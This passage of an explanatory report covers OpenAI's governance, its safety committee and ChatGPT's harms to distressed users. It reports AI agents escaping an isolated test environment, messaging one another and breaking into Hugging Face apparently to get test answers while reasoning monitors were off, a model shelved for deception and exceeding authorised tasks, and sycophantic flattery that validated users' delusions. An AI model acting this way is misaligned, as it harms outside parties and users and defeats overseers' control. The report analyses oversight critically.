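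Musk alleged at the trial that OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had in effect stolen a charity. Altman replied that he found that framing hard to understand, and that only a for-profit structure could have raised enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The judge had told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The testimony is therefore better evidence about honesty and control than about OpenAI's safety work. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from the board, but Altman was still a director in September 2026.

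### Why the board dismissed Altman

In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked for the company. The outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, held no shares in it. On 17 November Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. Their only public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

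The directors gave more of their reasons under oath. Fortune (2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed writing the board a memo in 2023 that accused Altman of setting executives against one another and of a "consistent pattern of lying". According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others copied this dishonesty. She also described growing doubts about whether the board was meaningfully overseeing the company when the stakes for safety were about to rise. In a 2024 interview, Toner had said that directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures.

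One of those procedures was review by the Deployment Safety Board, an internal group that was supposed to assess models before release. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety policy at OpenAI until 2024, testified that Microsoft offered GPT-4 to users in India through its Bing search engine before the group had evaluated it. NeuronFeed lists the episode among the concerns that led to Altman's dismissal. Campbell did not consider the model very dangerous but wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents before its models became more powerful. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she agreed when questioned by OpenAI's lawyers that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI.

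The distrust was mutual. Brockman testified that he had supported removing Toner from the board. He said he had also supported removing D'Angelo, or at least excluding him from some decisions, after D'Angelo's company Quora launched a rival chatbot. WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’* reports that Brockman gave no reason for removing Toner. D'Angelo had a conflict of interest, but so does an executive who helps choose which outsiders supervise him.

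An outside review partly supports Altman. The law firm WilmerHale, hired by the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety or OpenAI's finances. It also found that his conduct did not require the board to remove him. OpenAI published only a summary. Altman apologised for how he had handled a dispute with one former director. These findings fit most of the testimony, since the directors complained mainly about honesty. But a part-time board depends on the chief executive for much of what it knows about safety, so it can't oversee safety properly if it doesn't believe him.

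### Five days in November

The directors had clear legal authority but had not prepared for the reaction. They gave staff almost no explanation, and McCauley testified that the directors soon heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been an "evil coup".

Microsoft had promised OpenAI about $13 billion and supplied its computing power, but it had no seat on the board. Semafor reported that week that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's latest investment, much of which was to come as cloud computing rather than cash. On 20 November Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI lab, and soon made clear that their colleagues could join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever also signed,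 and testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

The employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy some of the employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. The sale looked doubtful without Altman. Some investors considered suing the board, but they had weak grounds, since OpenAI had told them from the start that its directors need not protect their returns. They lobbied to have Altman reinstated instead.

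According to the staff letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That could be true if a lab had become dangerous enough. In Weiss's example of an investor who threatens a guardian, the company closes if the guardian refuses. OpenAI's directors faced a worse prospect: if they refused, most of the researchers would continue the same work at Microsoft, which already had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology and had no nonprofit board above it. Microsoft's offer of jobs made the employees' threat to leave credible, because they could carry it out without losing their careers.

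Altman returned on 22 November under a compromise. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. Altman regained his board seat the following March, after the review. The episode showed that the board could choose a chief executive only if enough of the staff would work for that person.

### Staff shares and "amoral drift"

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that this problem has a deeper cause than one clumsy dismissal. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used "amoral drift" for the tendency of companies with social aims to end up with owners who care only about profit. A bidder who plans to drop a costly ethical policy can offer more for the shares, and each small shareholder accepts because refusing alone would change nothing. Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream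 maker Unilever bought in 2000, is a common example. The note applies the idea to AI labs that have tried to keep investors from taking control. Staff paid in shares can still pull these labs towards profit, because the labs can't do without them.

Suppose an employee owns shares worth $2 million and expects a cautious decision by the board to halve their value. She would lose $1 million, and seven hundred employees in her position would lose $700 million in total, while an outside director without shares would lose nothing. Any harm the decision prevents would otherwise have fallen mostly on strangers. This matters even if the employees aren't greedy, because people find it easier to believe a decision is mistaken when it costs them a lot of money.

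The comparison with a takeover is imperfect. A shareholder who sells to a bidder gets the higher price whether or not her sale affects the result, but nobody paid OpenAI's staff for signing the letter. Many of them also trusted Altman, knew little about the board's reasons and feared for their jobs. Business Insider later reported that some had felt pressure from colleagues to sign. The letter would probably have attracted many signatures even if staff had owned no shares.

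A later dispute is better evidence that shares can influence staff. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and OpenAI dropped it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, had been willing to give up shares worth most of his family's wealth rather than sign. His case shows that staff can resist this financial pressure, but a mission is not very secure if it depends on sacrifices of that size.

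### The restructuring of October 2025

By 2024 OpenAI wanted to remove the cap on returns because the cap made it harder to raise money. SoftBank agreed in 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion but could reduce its contribution if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI continued to reject its critics' legal claims, writing to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that many of the arguments in a petition against it "collapse under a fair account of the facts" (OpenAI, 2025).

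In October 2025, the states agreed not to oppose a revised plan. Under that plan, the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation.

| Owner | Share of the company, October 2025 | Role in choosing its directors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, and possibly more if the share price rises more than tenfold | Appoints all of them |
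| Microsoft | About 27% | None |
| Staff and other investors | 47% | None |

The Foundation controls the board through special shares, called Class N. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025), the Foundation has the "sole" power to appoint the company's directors. The agreement doesn't describe the power to remove them as "sole", so other shareholders may also be able to remove a director. The Foundation would still choose the replacement.

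OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they make safety and security decisions. This is much stricter than a benefit corporation's usual duty, but how much it covers depends on what counts as a safety decision. Stopping a dangerous release clearly counts, but it is less clear whether using more of the company's scarce computing power for monitoring tests does, since that also affects revenue. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign led by lawyers and AI policy advocates who opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not explained how it decides which decisions count.

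The states could insist on such terms because OpenAI had started as a charity. They would have had no similar power over a company founded for profit. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) presents the outcome as concessions that protect charitable assets and put safety first. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), even the campaigners called it a substantial improvement on the first plan, though they still thought it contrary to the mission.

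*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the word "safely" disappeared from the mission statement in the nonprofit's tax filings. Critics also object that OpenAI removed safety from its mission. But the new wording has little legal effect, because the agreements protect the mission in the nonprofit's founding document, which must stay the same and now binds the company too.

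The restructuring also gave the Foundation a large stake in OpenAI, which ties its wealth to the company's share price. After OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, the stake was worth at least $190 billion by Not For Private Gain's estimate. The New York Times put the Foundation's assets at $167 billion in December, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). At $190 billion, a safety delay that cut the company's value by 1% would cost the Foundation $1.9 billion on paper, almost twice the $1 billion it had planned to spend in a year. The rule that directors consider only the mission is meant to stop them from weighing such losses.

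### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee is the body that can act on this rule. When OpenAI (2024) announced it that May, Altman was one of the four directors who led it, and it could only make recommendations to the board. It became more independent in September 2024, when Altman left and Zico Kolter became chairman. Kolter, who leads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, had joined the board a month earlier. OpenAI said at the time that his research focused mainly on AI safety.

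The 2025 agreements keep the committee under the Foundation and require a contract that effectively gives the committee the right to approve the company's safety and security practices. The committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk limits would permit it. Kolter cannot join the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

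Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had used its power. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", he said, in testimony that Not For Private Gain reproduces. On many other occasions the committee had asked for more data before its final review, which also caused delays. He said the company had not pushed back. His testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what the company sends it. But outsiders don't know which models it delayed, for how long or why, so they can't judge how much the delays hurt the company, which would have little reason to fight a delay of a week.

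The committee's weakness is that it is small. About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field (2026), and all of them work for the company. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". This fairly describes who does the daily work, but the Foundation agreed to supervise the company as well as make grants.

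### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models were running as agents, carrying out long tasks with little human direction. They escaped the test environment, apparently to find the answers to the test.

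| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | Agents that should be isolated from one another begin exchanging messages |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to the tests but advise that they need not stop them |
| 4 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal server |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after repairs |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

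Not For Private Gain compiled most of these dates from OpenAI's reports and a talk by its researchers. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI admitted that its software for monitoring its models' written reasoning did not run on the tests in question.

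Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained access to other organisations' systems during tests, but those incidents were smaller and resulted from an outside supplier's faulty set-ups. OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks and continued. This saved it time, while another company bore much of the risk.

Little is public about what the committee knew. OpenAI announced that the committee would oversee the investigation, but did not say whether anyone had told it about the earlier failures. In September, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) relayed a TechCrunch report that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents. The committee has authority over both the development and release of models, so it could have intervened. But it may not learn enough to act until a model comes up for final review, and these models caused damage months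 before then.

Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 16 November Bonta sued the company and the Foundation. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, misled the public about its safeguards and then obstructed his investigation. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint.

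OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major lab had identified. Its spokesman said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

Bonta is relying on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, even though he signed a detailed agreement with OpenAI a year earlier. The maximum penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would together owe at most $400,000. He could seek far more by counting misleading statements to customers, but the court orders he wants would matter more to OpenAI than penalties of this size.

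### A pause in training and a shelved model

OpenAI slowed development of its next model, Astra, after the break-in. In August it announced that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability under its main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. It paused some of Astra's training and testing until it could move the work to more secure systems. The largest training run restarted on 28 August, and OpenAI released Astra in early September.

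The pause slowed OpenAI down in a fierce race, so the framework had some effect. But OpenAI was also supposed to specify the framework's protections for critical models before any model reached that level, and it had not done so. Not For Private Gain fairly objects that the company was working out its rules after it needed them.

Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version that it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, as saying that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later version,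 GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

Giving up a finished model is a harder test of a lab's commitment than delaying one that isn't ready. The restructured board and committee may deserve some credit, though it is unclear whether the committee asked for the decision. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to give up the model. Businesses do not want to buy agents that deceive them or exceed their instructions, and a second break-in could have been disastrous while California was investigating the first. In the harm-sharing model, λ was unusually high for this kind of failure in September 2026, so an ordinary company with no mission might have made the same choice.

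David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned around the same time and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). The shelved model supports OpenAI's reply, while the decision to continue testing in July supports Robinson's criticism. One resignation isn't enough to show which is more typical, but Robinson's job left him better placed than most to compare OpenAI's published safety claims with its practice.

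### Has OpenAI kept its promises to the states?

Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance with each term in September 2026. Its facts about the agreements are mostly accurate, but the text of the agreements does not fully support several of its suspicions.

| Requirement | Campaigners' rating | What the agreements and evidence support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Committee can halt releases | Compliant | Kolter's testimony agrees |
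| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | Potentially noncompliant | No evidence of what directors considered |
| Company supplies the nonprofit with staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant | No known request that the company refused |
| Most company directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Company's board judges independence itself |
| Second director who serves only the nonprofit | To be determined | Appointed on 9 September |
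| Yearly public report on the mission | To be determined | None by early September |

The break-in shows that OpenAI ran its tests badly, but not that the directors broke the rule on safety decisions, which concerns their reasons. A board could break the rule by approving a safe model for the sake of profit, or obey it and still make a terrible mistake. The rule is hard to enforce because an outsider would need minutes or emails to prove a breach. On resources, the Foundation has a stronger position than the campaigners' rating suggests, because its board decides any disagreement with the company about what the Foundation reasonably needs. The directors can therefore demand staff for the committee, and they share the blame if it lacks them.

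Most of those directors also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that the heads of two banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards in July 2026. Both banks are customers of OpenAI, and by the campaigners' count, six of the ten directors at the time had business ties to OpenAI or its market. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the deal, says that Altman holds more than $2 billion in stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. It also cites a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares. Such a contract may be good for OpenAI, and a director can stay out of the decision, but outside interests like these make a controlling person's incentives differ from the company's.

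The second nonprofit-only director is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join the Safety and Security Committee and be a nonvoting observer on the company's board. Until his appointment, Kolter was the only committee member who did not also sit on the company's board. Christiano wrote on joining that he saw a significant risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI in the near future, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce it to an acceptable level. His appointment satisfies Delaware's requirement of two nonprofit-only directors. California's text refers to a "current" director, which read literally means someone who was already on the board in October 2025, but even the *OpenAI Report Card* counts the requirement as met.

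The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The agreement with California does not set an exact date or list what the report must contain. The first anniversary of the restructuring fell on 28 October 2026. Ebrahim (2026), a scholar at Tufts University, notes that a benefit corporation's board decides what to report. OpenAI could therefore comply without revealing which models the committee delayed or what it knew before July.

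OpenAI filed preliminary papers in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026), and its finance chief has told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner. New shareholders would not automatically gain power over the board, because the Foundation would keep its special shares unless its directors chose to give them up. In that case, the Foundation would have to give California 21 days' notice before consenting to the change of control. The agreement gives the state no veto, but the attorney general could still go to court under charity law.

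## ChatGPT: engagement, flattery and users in distress

OpenAI's nonprofit board has a committee that can stop a dangerous model, but a chatbot can also do harm just by the way it talks to people. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and the new version praised almost anything users told it. AI researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to please users at the expense of the truth. OpenAI didn't intend this, but it had trained the model partly on what users liked and compared versions partly by how often people came back, and flattery did well on both measures.

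### How user ratings entered the training

OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to shape how ChatGPT responds. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

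The weight of each signal can determine which answer training favours. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for popularity, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If popularity counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.58. If it counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65, and training will push the model towards flattery even though nobody changed the definition of a good answer.

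OpenAI hasn't published its real weights. It believes the new signal, combined with other changes in the update, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

A thumbs-up also records only how someone feels when they read the answer. A person who is told that their poor business plan is brilliant may give the answer a thumbs-up, then lose money on the plan a year later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

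### Why OpenAI released the update

The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests. The company then ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their behaviour with other users'. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* in The New York Times. Four said users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

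The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH, and a member said it felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that some testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in their hands-on testing. If the employees are right, managers had a clearer warning than OpenAI has admitted.

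None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although its rival Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Managers therefore had to weigh good metrics against a few colleagues' impressions, and they relied on the metrics. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and his product team had come to treat the rate at which users returned as an important measure. OpenAI later said the release was "the wrong call".

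The A/B test could hardly have detected the most serious harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test on 100,000 people, that would be 70 users, too few to affect the average. Some of them might have given the model high ratings for agreeing with their delusions.

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Users immediately mocked it for calling them geniuses. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

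The previous version, known as GG, was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT annoyingly sycophantic. But GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. OpenAI released a less flattering default model, GPT-5, in August.

OpenAI withdrew a version that embarrassed it in public within three days, but took more than three months to replace a milder one. In March, Altman had received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe, and had asked colleagues to look into them. But these users were not complaining, and the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

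Some staff had seen the risk years earlier. In 2020 OpenAI supplied the model behind Replika, an app for making AI companions, and Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, found that the model sometimes gave disturbing advice about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. Krueger told the Times that some of the later harm to users had been foreseen.

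### How many users are in distress?

The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show that conversations can go badly wrong, but not how often. OpenAI has better data on how often this happens, and published some of it in October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*.

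| Sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Number of people, out of 800 million weekly users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

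The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* puts the total at about three million people a week. That is the sum of the three groups, but some people are in more than one, so the real total must be lower.

OpenAI wrote definitions of worrying conversations, had clinicians review them, and estimated how many users had conversations that met the definitions. Rare conditions are hard to count this way. Suppose 500 people in a million are suicidal, and a detector finds 400 of them but also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the others. It will flag about 900 people, about 500 of them wrongly, and miss 100 who need help. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives and warns that its estimates may change substantially.

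The figures also don't show how many people ChatGPT made worse. About one in 20 American adults reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so a product with 800 million users will have many suicidal users even if it makes no one worse. In an earlier month-long study of 981 people, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. As with social media, unhappiness may partly cause heavy use.

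OpenAI reported a large improvement in how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about mental health, the GPT-5 model of August 2025 gave an acceptable response 27% of the time, and the October version 92%. For suicide and self-harm, the rate rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI designed the tests and scored them automatically, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Clinicians who compared the answers also preferred the new model to GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. An outside review by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o but still poor at detecting harmful patterns over a long conversation.

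If OpenAI could improve this much within two months, it could have done better earlier. The company lacked tests for the problem and a strong enough reason to build them.

### The wrongful-death suits

Adam Raine, a Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, according to his parents' *First Amended Complaint*. He died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that he mentioned suicide 213 times in his conversations and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 messages as self-harm content.

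Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the Raine family's claim that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm. If true, this is what the harm-sharing model would predict. Publishers have expensive lawyers and were already suing OpenAI, so λ was high for copyright, while it was close to zero for a teenager's private conversations until the Raines sued.

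The family also alleges that Altman moved up GPT-4o's launch in 2024 to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Seven more suits with similar claims followed in November 2025 (Axios, *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health*, 2025). The claim about timing has some independent support, since the Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful for its staff but that it had not cut corners.

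More time for those tests would probably not have saved anyone in these cases, because the tests covered dangers such as help with biological weapons. To connect the hurried launch to a death, the families will have to show that OpenAI would have used the extra weeks to test long, emotional conversations.

In October 2025 the Raines added an allegation that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules. They cite the Model Spec, in which OpenAI publishes how its models should behave, and earlier guidelines. The family says that in 2022 ChatGPT was supposed to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI instructed it to stay in such conversations. In February 2025, two months before Adam died, the company removed suicide and self-harm from a list of prohibited content (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says*, 2025). Ostrovsky (2025) reports in TIME that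 the new allegation changes the case from one about recklessness to one about intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages.

OpenAI had a respectable reason to drop automatic refusals. A person who confides suicidal thoughts and gets a refusal may feel rejected and stop asking for help. The rules still prohibited the model from encouraging self-harm. But a model that continues the conversation has to keep responding well for hours. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations, and it also found that its filters sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. The policy is easier to defend than the decision to introduce it before the model could follow it reliably.

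OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot told Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI also argues that he broke its terms of use, and that Section 230, the federal liability shield for platforms, blocks the claims. His history weakens the case that ChatGPT was the only cause, but California courts usually ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. Those referrals help OpenAI less than they seem to, since apparently no one intervened in response to the 377 flagged messages.

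Judges have mostly ruled on procedure so far. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases be coordinated (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026)). The plaintiffs in eight of the cases described by The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) include the families of five people who died, aged 16 to 48. In April, a federal judge refused to pause a related suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). On the same day, a state judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until a further hearing, after his former girlfriend said that ChatGPT had fuelled his delusions about her (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged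 Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). The order is unusual because it restricted one allegedly dangerous user before a trial.

New suits were still being filed in October, including one over the death of Mathias Habib at 15. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT led him into conversations about life as suffering and death as freedom. If a court accepts this account, OpenAI could not defend itself by pointing to earlier risk factors, as it has in the Raine case.

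State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026 and eight more states on 14 October, all but one of which have Republican attorneys general. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe when it wasn't, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. The claims closely resemble those Meta settled two months earlier. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that states should make rules for the whole industry rather than for one company (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

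### Protections for teenagers, and Character.AI

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. Parents can link their account to their teenager's, restrict what ChatGPT does and receive an alert if their child seems to be planning self-harm. Like Instagram's break reminder, the controls work only if someone turns them on, so they probably don't reduce ChatGPT use much. They help least when a teenager hides an account from parents who don't know there is a problem. According to Pinkston (2026), OpenAI announced a similar option for adults in March 2026 that lets them name a trusted contact for ChatGPT to notify.

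Age prediction goes further because it applies by default. Altman announced it in September 2025, and OpenAI began using it widely in January 2026. Software estimates from people's behaviour whether they are under 18, and gives those it classes as minors a more restricted ChatGPT. Adults it mistakes for minors must prove their age, so OpenAI risks annoying paying customers. The system also served OpenAI commercially, because the company could not sell adult content without a way to keep children out. In August 2026 OpenAI added ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stricter limits.

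Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a startup whose users talk to invented characters, in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. The company had argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech, which the judge was not prepared to accept at that stage. It also disputed that the app was a product, which matters because, as Futurism explains, product liability law does not cover services. The judge kept Google, which had close ties to the startup, and both Character.AI founders in the case. Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia, thinks this could matter for other founders who are personally involved in a harmful product.

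In October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said minors made up less than 10% of its users. Senators had just introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, and federal regulators were investigating. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

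Character.AI gave up a small part of its audience to remove most of its legal risk. OpenAI would lose more if it did the same and closed ChatGPT to teenagers, because they also use it for homework, and many of them would lose a useful tool. But homework help doesn't require a chatbot that acts as a confidant, so OpenAI could restrict personal conversations much more than it has and still let teenagers use ChatGPT.

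### GPT-4o's admirers and the plan for adult content

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained that they had lost a friend. Altman restored the old model for paying customers within days. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. The goals in an accompanying memo included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The Wall Street Journal later reported that in a December memo Altman called for "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI had also used such signals in developing HH, although by December it had tests for sycophancy.

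OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite renewed protests. It said that only 0.1% of users chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) estimates at about 100,000 people. If all of them had paid $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $24 million a year, or about 0.2% of its 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion. Retiring the model was right on safety grounds, but it also cost OpenAI little. In August 2025, when OpenAI feared losing far more customers, it had given in to protests.

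The users who protested had a case, because many were adults who found the model comforting and had not been harmed by it, and losing it suddenly could distress a lonely person. Altman also appealed to respect for adults' choices in October 2025, when he promised erotic conversations for users who verified their age. He said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Erotica could win back users who found GPT-5 cold, and rivals such as Grok already offered it.

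OpenAI postponed the feature more than once. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the company's well-being advisers opposed it, and that the age-prediction system had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. OpenAI gave up some possible growth by doing so, but it also avoided a new source of lawsuits.

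### Subscriptions and advertising

Altman said in 2024 that advertising would be a last resort for OpenAI. The company began testing ads in February 2026 for American adults who use ChatGPT for free or on its cheapest subscription. Most users pay nothing, and according to The Information, OpenAI forecast in 2025 that free users would bring in $1 billion in 2026 and nearly $25 billion in 2029.

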